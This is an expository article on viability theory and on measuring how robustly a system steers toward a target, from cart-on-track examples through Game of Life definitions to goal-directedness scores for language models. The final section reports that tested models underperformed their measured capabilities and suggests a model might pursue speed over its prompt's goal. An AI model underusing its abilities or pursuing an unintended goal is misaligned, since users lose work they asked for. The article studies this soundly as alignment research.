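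min{ h(x) − V, −∂V/∂τ + max over u, min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0

Here ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. As τ grows, V often settles to a fixed function. The time term then disappears:

min{ h(x) − V, max over u, min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0

At each state, either the current margin is the smallest the system will have, or V stays constant under the best control against the worst disturbance.

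The cart's solution for D below 1 is

V(x, v) = 1 − max{ |x|, |x + v|v| / (2(1 − D))| }

The second term inside the maximum is the distance from the centre at which a fully braking cart would stop. For a cart in the right half moving right, the gradient of V is −1 in position and −v/(1 − D) in velocity, so V changes at the rate −v − v(u + d)/(1 − D). The best control, u = −1, and the worst disturbance, d = D, make this rate zero, as the equation requires.

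V also gives the safest action, which is the u that maximizes V(f(x, u)) in discrete time and ∇V · f in continuous time. For the cart just described, that is full braking. An operator who just wants to keep the cart on the track needs to brake fully only at the edge of the kernel, where V = 0.

The gradient does not always single out an action. At x = −0.5 with velocity 0.5, the cart is moving away from the nearer end of the track. If it brakes in time, its margin will never fall below the present 0.5, so a small change in velocity does not affect V, and every push is equally good for the moment.

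The sizes of the values also depend on how the analyst measures the margin. Replacing 1 − |x| with 1 − x² gives the same kernel but different values inside it, so a value of 0.2 is meaningful only in the units of h.

Software usually solves the equation on a grid, which needs much more computation as the number of variables grows. Wang and colleagues did this for a car on a race track, with five variables for its position, heading, speed and turning rate. The safe region shrank away from the edges of the track as speed rose. They also warn that V can be discontinuous when the horizon is infinite. The cart at D = 1 is an example. At rest in the centre it has a value of 1, but if it is moving at all, the disturbance can push it arbitrarily far off the track.

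### Enclosures and the direction of error

A filter that relies on too small a safe set intervenes earlier than necessary, while one that relies on too large a set may intervene too late to prevent failure. An approximate safe set should therefore lie inside the true one, and an approximate set of doomed states should contain all the true doomed states.

Several of the shortcuts above err in the harmful direction by including doomed states in the computed kernel. Stopping the removal algorithm early leaves such states on the list, a coarse grid often adds some, and discounting can too. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) states the general rule that each unfinished list from the removal algorithm contains the whole kernel, while any set in which the system can remain lies inside the kernel. Computing a capture basin instead starts from the target and adds states that can reach it, so every unfinished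 set lies inside the basin.

An error can also arise between time steps, because a system may leave K and return before the next check. Maidens, Kaynama and colleagues prevent this error in *Lagrangian methods for approximating the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems* by shrinking K by the furthest distance the system can move in one step. For the cart with speeds up to 2 and a time step of 0.1, every edge moves inward by about 0.22. The paper proves that the set computed from the shrunken K lies inside the true kernel for the chosen time horizon.

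Enclosure methods compute with sets of states instead of single points. The simplest enclosure is a box, which gives each variable an interval. Arithmetic extends to intervals, so that [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. In *Capture Basin Approximation using Interval Analysis*, Lhommeau, Jaulin and Hardouin use such rules to compute boxes that are certain to contain every trajectory that starts in a given box.

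The boxes can grow much faster than the sets they enclose, which is called the wrapping effect. Under the policy u = −x, the cart's position and velocity move in a circle, so a square of starting states returns unchanged after one full turn. If the program draws a new upright box around the rotated one after every eighth of a turn, the sides grow by a factor of √2 each time and are 16 times too long by the end of the turn.

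Other shapes reduce it. For a linear system, one step back in time requires transforming a set, adding another set to it and intersecting the result with K. Each shape handles some of these operations exactly:

| Shape | Rotate or shear | Add two | Intersect two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | no | yes | yes |
| Ellipsoid, a stretched ball | yes | no | no |
| Zonotope, a sum of line segments | yes | yes | no |
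| Polytope, a convex shape with flat sides | yes | yes | yes |

Polytopes give exact answers but can gain many corners at every step. An ellipsoid's memory use stays the same, but fitting it inside the true set at each step loses some of the set. Maidens and colleagues used polytopes to compute the viability kernel for a cart with a maximum push of 0.3, a time step of 0.1, and limits of 0.5 on position and speed. The algorithm stopped after 16 rounds, close to the 17 steps the cart needs to brake from its top speed, and returned a polytope with 34 corners in under two seconds.

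The control also has to differ between starting states in the set. *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019) computes inner approximations using zonotopes. For a similar cart, it found no viable set unless the control could depend on the starting state. The reason is the same as for the operator who did not know which way the cart was moving.

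Monnet and colleagues use boxes to compute an inner and an outer approximation of the kernel. They start with a small region already proved viable and apply two tests to every other box. If one control takes the whole box into the proved region without leaving K, the box is viable. If every control takes the whole box into states already known to be non-viable, the box is non-viable too. When neither test succeeds, the program cuts the box in two and tries again. Both tests use enclosures that may be too large, which can make a test fail but cannot put a box in the wrong class.

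One test of the method used a car with a weak engine that had to stay on a hilly road between two cliffs. Finding the first viable regions, around points where the car can stand still, took 10 seconds. Expanding them and ruling out states from which the car could not stay on the road took 1 hour and 23 minutes, and still left a band of undecided boxes along the boundary. A filter should count those boxes as unsafe.

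*A Quantitative Approach* gives similar guarantees for the value function by computing a lower and an upper bound on V for each grid cell. A positive lower bound proves the whole cell safe, and a negative upper bound proves that failure is unavoidable from every state in it. The algorithm splits only the undecided cells. The lower bound holds even if the program tests just a sample of the possible controls, because one good control is enough. The upper bound holds only if the set of controls is finite and the program tests all of them, since an untested control might have kept the system safe.

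## Measuring how robustly a system steers toward a target

The cart's kernel has an area of 5.33, but a particular policy may keep the cart on the track from only part of it. That part is the policy's closed-loop basin, and comparing its area with the kernel's shows how close the policy comes to the best possible. Together with a few other numbers, this comparison can measure, from behaviour alone, how robustly a system steers toward a target.

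### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

The AI alignment researcher Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that moves toward a small target set from anywhere in a much broader basin of attraction, and still gets there if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley is a simple example, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and a push only delays it. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it does not return to the old one.

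Some computer programs also fit the definition. Suppose a program finds √2 by starting from a guess x and repeatedly moving it a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, it can still end at 1.414. With a step size of 0.001, the basin includes every positive number up to 15, but −1 leads to −1.414, and from 23 the guesses grow without limit.

Flint's definition applies to the whole system, so it doesn't require dividing the system into a part that steers and a part that is steered. He suggests comparing systems by their robustness (how many kinds of disturbance they withstand, and how large) and their retargetability (whether a small change gives them a different target). A robot that pushes the ball to the bottom of the valley is more robust than the valley alone, because it can push the ball over a barrier. It is also easier to retarget,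 because changing a few numbers in its memory could send the ball somewhere else, whereas without the robot someone would have to reshape the valley.

### A version for the Game of Life

Krakovna and Kumar's *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* gives exact definitions of robustness and retargetability in Conway's Game of Life, a very simple world where each cell of an infinite grid is live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The world has no separate control input, so an "agent" can only be an arrangement of cells.

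They call the arrangement under study a pattern p and the board around it a context c, and they write c(p) for the board that results from placing p in c. A property P is a set of boards and corresponds to the target set. The pattern p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if

∀ c ∈ C, ∃ t such that the board c(p) is in P after t steps

The basin of attraction of p for P is the largest C for which this holds.

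The main example is the eater, a small stationary pattern that can absorb certain moving patterns and then regain its shape. Gliders are five-cell patterns that move diagonally. Let C be a set of boards that contain only the eater and gliders approaching it on a path where it can absorb them, and let P contain only the board with the eater alone. Every board in C eventually turns into the board in P, so the eater is robust for P within C. A block, a stationary square of four live cells, also stays in place if left alone, but a collision can easily destroy it.

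In control theory terms, the starting state includes both the context and any disturbances, and the basin is a closed-loop basin. For example, a glider that will hit the eater at step 50 is already on the board at step 0. For the cart, the disturbance d instead comes from outside and can change at every moment.

The definition gives trivial results if P is too large. If P contains every board on which a pattern could start, that pattern is robust for P in every context, because it reaches P at step 0. Krakovna and Kumar therefore say that a system looks more like an optimizer when C is larger and P is smaller, but they leave open how to measure size. Their candidates include the number of boards in P, the number of live cells, and the length of the shortest description of P. They also had to withdraw the empty board as an example of an optimizing system. They had counted it because a few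 stray cells on it die out, but stray cells also die out in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would have qualified.

A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, some small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal within the same set of contexts. A glider gun, which emits a stream of gliders, is retargetable for four goals, because rotating it can send the gliders into any quarter of the board. A pattern that works as a general-purpose computer is retargetable for many more, because changing its input changes its output. Krakovna and Kumar point out that retargetability may conflict with robustness. If changing the input is enough to change the target, a stray glider that hits the input can also change the target.

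Another proposal, in *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, is to flip each cell around a glider gun in turn, run the board for 1,000 generations and count how many gliders are lost. The resulting chart would show whether the gun fails gradually or all at once. According to the post, no single number can probably capture robustness, because a system can withstand large changes in some variables and almost none in others.

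### Four numbers

A profile of several numbers avoids having to combine these different aspects into one. The analyst first fixes the target or the limits, a region of starting states and the disturbances to consider, and then finds the following:

| Number | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Basin share | the share of starting states in the policy's closed-loop basin | published |
| Relative share | the basin's size divided by the size of the set the best policy could achieve | assembled here from published quantities |
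| Disturbance limit | the largest disturbance under which the system still reaches the target or stays within bounds | published in several forms |
| Target count | how many other targets the system would reach after a small change | assembled here from Krakovna and Kumar's definition |

The set of states from which the best policy succeeds is the viability kernel if the task is to stay within bounds, and the capture basin if it is to reach a target. *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) reports that viability theorists have already proposed the kernel's volume as a measure of viability. Dividing the volume of the actual policy's basin by the volume of the best policy's set distinguishes a weak policy from a difficult situation. A basin share of 30% is poor if the best policy could achieve 90%, but excellent if it could achieve only 31%.

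The disturbance limit depends on whether the disturbance happens once or continues. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) collects several measures for single shocks. The minimal critical shock is the smallest displacement that can take a system from its usual state out of the basin. The maximal non-critical shock is the largest displacement from which it can still return. The two can differ widely if the basin is long and narrow. The paper also measures the typical time a system takes to return, which the four numbers leave out.

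*Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks* applies the idea of a smallest fatal shock to power grids. In one simulation, the shock first overloaded one line, but the final overload occurred on a different line deeper in the network, so the place where the grid finally failed was not its weak point.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) studies continuing disturbances in a model of a runner as a mass on a springy leg. At each step, the policy chooses the angle at which the leg lands, and noise then changes that angle. With a linear spring, no policy can guarantee that the runner keeps going once the noise exceeds 10.75° in either direction. With a two-part leg that acts as a nonlinear spring, the limit is 20°. The two legs have the same viable states without noise, so comparing kernel sizes alone would not reveal the difference. A particular policy may fail at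 noise levels well below these limits.

### The cart with half-strength brakes

Suppose the cart's policy brakes at half strength whenever the cart is moving. Once the cart has stopped, the policy holds it still with a push of up to 0.5. Braking from speed v now takes a distance of v² instead of v²/2. With no disturbance, the cart therefore stays on the track if |x| ≤ 1 and

x + v² ≤ 1 when v ≥ 0
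−x + v² ≤ 1 when v ≤ 0

The basin has an area of

2 ∫₀^√2 (2 − v²) dv = 8√2/3 ≈ 3.77

and the relative share is 3.77/5.33 = 0.71. Halving the brakes costs the cart 29% of its viable states.

The basin share also depends on which region of starting states the analyst chooses. With positions from −1 to 1 and velocities from −2 to 2, the basin share is 47%. If the analyst allows velocities from −4 to 4, it drops to 24%, although the policy is the same. The relative share stays at 0.71 because both regions contain the whole kernel. With velocities only from −1 to 1, the region excludes the fast states where weak brakes matter most, and the relative share rises to 0.91.

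Changing the units of position or velocity does not affect the relative share, but replacing velocity with another variable can. If the analyst spreads the starting states evenly over kinetic energy instead of velocity, fast carts count for more and the relative share falls from 0.71 to 0.50. The analyst therefore needs to state how likely each starting state is.

Against a continuing disturbance of size D, half-strength brakes can slow the cart at a rate of only 0.5 − D. The basin's area shrinks to (16/3)√(0.5 − D) and reaches zero at D = 0.5, while the kernel vanishes only at D = 1. The largest disturbance that a cart starting at rest in the centre can withstand is also 0.5.

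A single shock that changes only the velocity must change it by more than 1 to put a half-braked cart, initially at rest in the centre, outside the basin. For a cart with the best policy, the threshold is 1.41. A smaller shock is enough if it also changes the position. For example, the half-braked cart ends up outside the basin if a shock shifts it slightly more than 0.5 to the right and gives it a rightward velocity of 0.71. This shock has a size of only 0.87 if a unit of position counts the same as a unit of velocity. The comparison depends on the units, and Morr and colleagues suggest weighting the variables when they are of different kinds.

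Two other policies show why one number is not enough. The spring policy from earlier, u = −x, keeps the cart on the track if x² + v² ≤ 1, which is a circle of area 3.14. A homing policy sets

u = c − x − 2v, cut off at −1 and 1

so it pulls the cart toward a chosen position c and brakes as the cart speeds up. With c = 0 it already brakes fully everywhere on the kernel's curved edge, so it keeps the cart on the track from the whole kernel.

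| Policy | Area of the basin | Relative share | Disturbance limit from rest at the centre | Track sections it can be set to stop in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-strength brakes | 3.77 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Spring | 3.14 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Homing, c = 0 | 5.33 | 1.00 | at least 0.75 | 20 |

The spring policy has a relative share of 0.59 but cannot withstand any continuing disturbance. However weak it is, a disturbance that always pushes in the direction the cart is moving widens the cart's oscillations until it leaves the track.

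For the last column, the track is divided into 20 sections of length 0.1. By changing c in the homing policy, the analyst can make a cart that starts at rest anywhere on the track settle in any chosen section. Changing the strength of the half-strength brakes also changes where the cart stops, but the stopping place still depends on the cart's starting position and speed, so no setting makes any section a target. The count of 20 depends on the section length, and sections half as long would give 40. The count is useful only for comparing systems with the same list of targets and the same rule for what counts as a small change.

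The disturbance limit also changes with the target. The homing policy keeps the cart on the track against pushes of up to at least 0.75, but a steady push of 0.2 makes the cart settle at 0.2 instead of 0. If the target is to stop within 0.1 of the centre, the policy's limit is only 0.1.

### Estimating the basin share by sampling

The cart's basin has a formula, but most systems are too complicated for one, so researchers estimate the basin share from simulations. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, describe the method for basin stability, the probability that a system returns to its usual state or cycle after a random disturbance. They draw n starting states at random, simulate each until its outcome is clear, and count the number of runs that return, m. The estimate is m/n.

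Hellmann and colleagues introduced survivability, the share of starting states from which a system stays within given limits up to a chosen time. They estimate it in the same way, except that a run can stop as soon as it crosses a limit. Both measures are basin shares for a system that follows fixed rules.

If the true share is p, each run succeeds with probability p, like the toss of a biased coin. The outcome of one run has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. The standard error of the estimate is therefore

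√(p(1 − p)/n)

For the half-braked cart, p is 0.47, and 1,000 runs give a standard error of about 0.016.

This formula does not depend on the number of variables, because each run produces a single yes or no whether the system has two variables or two thousand. A grid has to cover the whole space, so with 10 points per variable, each extra variable multiplies the number of points by 10. Sampling avoids this because it estimates only the basin's volume, not its shape.

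Hellmann and colleagues measured survivability in a model of the Scandinavian power grid with 236 connected nodes. Each node has a phase and a frequency, for a total of 472 variables. In each run, they gave one node a random phase and frequency, left the others in their normal state, and simulated the next 18 seconds. A run survived if the frequency deviation stayed below a threshold at every node. With 300 runs per node, the standard error was below 0.03 even in the worst case, a survival probability of 0.5. They found no significant correlation between a node's survivability and its basin stability. A disturbance at some nodes could cause dangerous swings in frequency even though the grid would later have settled down.

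These results apply to disturbances at one node at a time. The grid has 472 variables, but each set of 300 runs varied only two of them. Disturbances that hit several nodes at once could have quite different effects.

Sampling also estimates very small shares poorly. A basin that covers half the range of each of 20 variables fills about a millionth of the region, so 1,000 runs would almost certainly miss it. The estimate would then be zero, with a tiny standard error. Schultz and colleagues note that keeping the relative error under control requires a number of runs proportional to 1/p, where p is the basin's share of the region. Rare failures are hard to measure for the same reason. If all 300 runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be around 1%. Adding variables also makes each run slower, and *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) puts the increase in run time at linear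 or worse.

The formula also assumes that the simulation gets each outcome right. Schultz and colleagues tested this with a driven pendulum that can settle into several kinds of motion, with basins so interwoven that a rounding error can change the outcome of a run. With 1,000 runs, the errors largely cancelled out, and most of the estimated shares stayed within one standard error. In a second system, where every point of one basin has points of another arbitrarily close to it, changing the precision of the arithmetic changed the estimates by up to 50%. They recommend repeating the estimate at lower precision and checking that the difference is smaller than the standard error.

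Newer methods are designed to get more information from each simulation. *Bayesian Basin Tracking* (2026) follows basins as a parameter of the system changes. For networks of 100 coupled oscillators, it found a larger average basin for the synchronised state than an earlier study had reported, but the same overall pattern.

Random sampling is much less useful for the other numbers. The smallest shock among the failed runs gives only an upper bound on the minimal critical shock, because a smaller fatal shock may lie between the samples. The relative share poses a more basic problem, because testing whether a state is in the kernel requires knowing the best control, whereas testing whether it is in the closed-loop basin only requires running the policy. For this reason, Hellmann and colleagues consider sampling methods impossible for the kernel.

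A partial solution is to compare the policy with a better one. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) describes a policy trained to bring a simulated vehicle back to a small region where a simple controller is known to be safe. In tests on about 4.9 million combinations of lateral position, speed and heading, a hand-designed policy reached the region safely within a second from 22.7% of them, and the trained policy from 32.6%. The best possible policy must do at least as well as the trained one, so the hand-designed policy's relative share is at most 0.70. The same reasoning works for the paper's ten-variable drone, where computing the kernel was impractical. The hand-designed policy recovered from 60% of sampled states and the trained one from 84%, so the hand-designed policy's relative share is at most 0.71. Because this method gives only an upper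 bound, it can show that a policy is far from the best but not that it is close.

### Reaching a target and staying viable

A policy can do well at reaching a target and badly at staying within bounds, or the reverse. From the starting region of area 8, the spring policy takes the cart through the centre of the track in 70% of cases but keeps it on the track in only 39%. The other carts that reach the centre cross it too fast and run off the far end. The half-strength brakes keep the cart on the track in 47% of cases but almost never stop it exactly at the centre.

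Krakovna and Kumar make a similar distinction. A pattern achieves a property if the board has it at some step, and fixes the property if the board has it at every step from some point on. They define robustness in terms of achieving, which is the easier condition to meet. The two conditions are equivalent if the board never leaves the target set once it has entered it.

Staying within bounds along the way can matter as much as the final state. Hellmann and colleagues illustrate this with a model of the carbon cycle, in which some trajectories pass through a state with almost no carbon on land before plants recover. Basin stability counts these runs as successes because the system returns to normal, while survivability counts them as failures because human civilisation would not survive until the recovery. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems*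 (2016) combines both conditions and counts only runs that return to the usual state without crossing the limits. The starting states of these runs correspond to a capture basin for a system with no controls.

### Survival as a system's own goal

In all these measures the analyst chooses the target. Some researchers who study living things look instead for a goal that belongs to the system itself, and identify that goal as survival. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) defines goal-directedness as "viability-biased maintenance", meaning that a system acts in ways that maintain the conditions for its own existence.

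They argue that a tendency to return to a preferred state is too weak a criterion of goal-directedness, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all have it. A thermostat returns a room to 20°C because a person chose that temperature, and it would work just as well at 15°C. A cell keeps its chemistry within certain limits because it would otherwise fall apart, and it continually rebuilds the parts that do this. On this view, only the cell has a goal of its own. They also distinguish goal-directedness from agency, which they say requires a system to anticipate possible futures and adjust how it interacts with its environment accordingly.

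This approach uses viability theory with a particular choice of the constraint set K. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) traces the approach to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who described living things as moving within fixed physiological limits. Here, K contains the states of the organism and its environment in which the organism can exist, and the organism dies if the state leaves K. The closed-loop basin contains the states from which the organism's actual behavior keeps it alive.

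*Cognition spaces* (2026) turns this into a measure of agency. It assigns each state a viability, which is higher the further the system is from breaking down, and adds up the expected viability over a period. Agency is how strongly this total depends on the system's own policy. A rock scores low because nothing it does affects how long it lasts. If only survival counts, a cart that has left its kernel scores zero, because it will run off the track whatever it does. The same cart could score high a moment earlier, so the measure describes a system in a particular situation, not the system in general.

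*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) distinguishes survival from agency, observing that many living things persist with little control over their future, while many controlled machines can act but cannot maintain themselves. It therefore treats self-maintenance as one ingredient of agency and also requires that the system's choices make a stable difference to what happens outside it.

A system can also steer toward a target that destroys it. A guided missile corrects its course in wind and follows a moving target, so it has a large basin and a high disturbance limit, but hitting the target destroys it. The six-state system whose policy led to failure from every starting state is another example. A measure based on survival would miss the steering in both cases. Such a measure may be a good account of what makes a goal the system's own, but it leaves out goals that designers or training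 give to a machine.

It also does not fully remove the analyst's choice. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) states that, in its framework, the scientist chooses the function that measures viability, although there may be an objective way to derive it. It defends the choice on the grounds that a system acting over time almost always has to keep existing to achieve anything else. If so, systems with very different goals get similar scores on a survival measure. A robot that delivers medicine and one that steals it both have to keep their batteries charged, and only a measure with a stated target can distinguish them.

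## Checking whether the measure tracks goal-directedness

A measure with a stated target can still give a high score to something that has no goal. This is difficult to check because researchers have no agreed definition of a goal against which to compare the scores. *Defining optimization*, an overview, reports that the field has not settled on a formal definition of an optimizing system. *Math for AI safety* (2026) only begins to define goals, and it presents two competing views of an agent, as a utility maximiser and as an active predictor. Analysts can still test the measure on simple cases where most people agree on whether the system has a goal.

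### A ball in a bowl

Like the ball in a valley that Flint counts as an optimizing system, a ball in a bowl has a large basin, but few people would say that it has a goal. For small movements, a ball with the right amount of friction obeys

x' = v
v' = −x − 2v

Under the homing policy with c = 0, the cart obeys the same equations as the ball, as long as the push stays within its limit. From the same start, the ball and the cart follow the same path, so any measure based only on these paths gives both the same value.

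*Defining optimization* accepts this consequence. It counts systems with attractors as optimizers, even boring ones, and reserves "agent" for a more interesting class. On this view, the basin measures steering, and having a goal requires something more. The number of targets a system can switch to may help distinguish the two, since changing c moves the cart's target, while moving the ball's target usually requires a new bowl. But tilting a shallow bowl slightly also moves its lowest point, so the result depends on which changes count as small.

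A better check is to change what the actions do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone reverses the cart's motor, so that a push meant to go right goes left. The homing rule now drives the cart away from the centre, but the cart keeps following it. The homing cart therefore fails the check, even though its basin fills the whole kernel. The ball also fails, because it has no action to reverse. A controller that learns from its results would pass, because it would correct the rule.

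A bottle cap raises a similar problem for measures of staying within bounds. If the constraint is that the water stays in the bottle, a capped bottle succeeds from every state that starts with the water inside. The analyst can check for this by starting the system outside the target, with the water already spilled. Spilled water does not return to the bottle, so the basin is no larger than the target.

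### Extra variables and different coordinates

Suppose the analyst adds a variable z to the cart's state, which starts anywhere between −1 and 1 and resets to zero at the next step. The target, which was a position and speed both within 0.1 of zero, now also requires z to be within 0.1 of zero. The homing policy's basin goes from 133 times the size of the target to 1,333 times, although the cart behaves exactly as before. Each further variable of this kind multiplies the ratio by another 10.

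The basin share doesn't have this problem. The extra variable doubles both the basin and the region of starting states, so the share stays at 67% and the relative share at 1.00. But a count of the kinds of disturbance the cart withstands goes up, because no change to z can harm the cart. The analyst can find such variables by comparing pairs of runs whose starting states differ only in z. If everything else evolves identically in every pair, the analyst can leave z out.

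This check doesn't help if the variable is the whole system. A program that keeps setting a stored number to zero has a basin of 256 states if the number has 8 bits, and about 18 billion billion if it has 64. The 64-bit program is no better at steering, and the basin covers 100% of the states in both cases. It is therefore safer to compare basins by their share of all states than by their size.

Shares still depend on how the analyst distributes the starting states, as the earlier change from velocity to kinetic energy showed. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* argues that calling a basin "large" and a target "small" assumes that all states are equally likely. If the target is more probable than the basin, the system was likely to end up there anyway. The paper proposes stating a probability for each set of states. Changing coordinates then makes no difference, as long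 as the probabilities are converted too.

The analyst still has to choose the probabilities, and the choice can reverse a comparison. With starting states spread evenly over the earlier region, the half-strength brakes did better than the spring policy, with 47% against 39%. The result differs between carts that start out moving toward the centre and those moving away from it:

| Starting direction | Half-strength brakes | Spring |
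|---|---|---|
| Toward the centre | 61% | 39% |
| Away from the centre | 33% | 39% |

If more than about 79% of carts start out moving away from the centre, the spring policy has the higher share. An analyst can check for this kind of sensitivity by recomputing the shares under a second plausible distribution of starting states. If the order of the systems changes, the ranking depends on the distribution as much as on the systems.

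### Targets chosen afterwards

The earlier example of a cart at rest at 0.3 showed that any system looks successful if the analyst picks the target after watching it. Utility functions have the same problem, since a function that gives every outcome the value zero makes every choice equally good and is therefore consistent with any behaviour. *Defining optimization* does not treat this as a serious threat to a definition, but a good definition has to explain why such targets don't count.

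Choosing the target after seeing where a system ends up inflates a basin measure, and testing on new runs shows by how much. Suppose a cart stops at random in one of 20 equal sections of track. If an analyst watches one run and picks the section where the cart stopped as the target, the success rate is 100% on that run but about 5% on new ones. The cart will still reach an overly broad target, such as "somewhere on the track", on new runs, so the analyst should also report how often a system acting at random would reach the target.

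### Measures that depend on the observer

Someone has to choose the target, even when it is fixed in advance. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on four such choices, which they together call a reference frame. The observer has to decide what separates the system from its surroundings, which variables count as causes, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

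A thermostat shows how much depends on these choices. The boundary might enclose only the dial and sensor, or the heater as well. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20" could have the goal of doing so. A working one might count as adaptive because it responds differently to cold and warm rooms, or as not adaptive because it always responds the same way to the same temperature. Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and offer no formal proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that one criterion could be how well it predicts or explains.

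Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, similarly conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective property of the system alone. They argue this from the difficulty of stating a goal precisely. For example, a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger.

Experiments can distinguish some of these alternatives. A thermostat might be steering the temperature of the room to 20°C, or only that of its own sensor. Holding a warm lamp near the sensor makes the two temperatures differ, and an ordinary thermostat then lets the room get cold. But the observer has to think of both descriptions before testing them, and a finer distinction is always possible.

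Fixing the frame in advance answers part of the objection. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) let the observer choose a "good set", such as all states with a room temperature between 19 and 25°C. They then check whether this set contains a non-empty set of states that the system never leaves once inside. The largest such set is the closed-loop basin for staying within bounds. Two observers who agree on the good set and the model can check whether such a set exists and should get the same answer.

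Agreement on the answer does not make the target the system's own. Virgo and colleagues prove that whenever such a set exists, an observer can consistently interpret the system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. This holds even for a doorstop, whose single "belief" never changes. It also holds for a detective who eliminates suspects one by one, so the existence of a basin doesn't distinguish the two. The interpretation is much more informative for the detective, though, because the detective's beliefs change with the evidence.

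People measure speed without difficulty, although it is also relative to a frame. A seated passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the ground. Physics has a rule for converting one speed into the other, but no such rule exists for agency. In practice, researchers can instead write down several plausible frames before the test and report the score in each. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures can be useful under conditions like these, when their assumptions are stated openly and they are used only in suitable settings.

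### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Another approach is to ask whether a goal is a good explanation of what the system does. *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares explaining a system as an agent pursuing a goal with explaining it as a device following a rule. The result depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can use each explanation. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle, because one system usually has many interpretations as an agent.

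MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn predictive power into a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. The analyst supplies a utility function U, which gives each outcome a value. For a single choice among n actions, the model of goal-seeking behaviour gives action a the probability

π_β(a) = exp(β E[U | a]) / (sum of the same expression over all n actions)

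Here E[U | a] is the expected utility of the action, given what the system observes. The number β sets how consistently the model picks better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it always picks the best one. The score is how much better this model predicts the actual choices than random guessing does, using the β that predicts best:

MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(a) − log(1/n) ]

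The average runs over the choices the system really makes. If there are several decisions, their terms are added.

In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right with equal probability. Obtaining the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. A mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time scores

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 + log 2 ≈ 0.19

and a mouse that always goes the right way scores log 2, about 0.69. A mouse that always goes the wrong way also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could carry a minus sign in such cases.

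They prove that the score is never negative, that rescaling all utilities does not change it, and that it is zero for a utility the system cannot affect. They also tested the score in a small grid world where the agent has to pass a cliff in gusty wind. The score fell toward zero as they made more of the agent's moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, because a policy can more easily reach a large goal by accident. Enlarging a target can only raise the basin share, so the two measures move in opposite directions here.

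Rajcic and Søgaard object that the measure fails when the goal is out of reach. If there is no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering at random both score zero. They also both score zero if a black hole swallows them whichever way they go. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that the score measures evidence of a goal, and these situations provide none. The obvious way to check whether a mouse is looking for cheese is to put some in the grid.

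The choice of variables is a more serious problem. If the utility function can reward a policy's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to its own text would reveal little. Computing the score also requires running various policies in the system's environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

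### Performance relative to capability

A system may miss its target because it is weak or because it does not use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these causes. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the system's average performance, R₀ is that of random choices, and R* is the best average a policy with the same relevant capabilities could achieve. A score of 1 means that the system uses its capabilities fully, even if it does the task badly.

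The relative share also compares a system with the best policy. But the cart's best policy is limited only by the motor and the track, while R* is limited by what the system itself can do.

Finding R* is the hard part. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated choosing the two tallest blocks based on estimates with errors of that size, and used the average height of the simulated towers as R*.

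In tests of eight models in March and April 2025, most did not use their full capabilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of R*.

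These results assume that a model uses its full capabilities on the short tasks used to estimate them. If it underperforms there too, R* is too low and the score is too high. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly may stop measuring because it is pursuing speed instead of the prompt's goal.

### Comparing the measures on a ball and a thermostat

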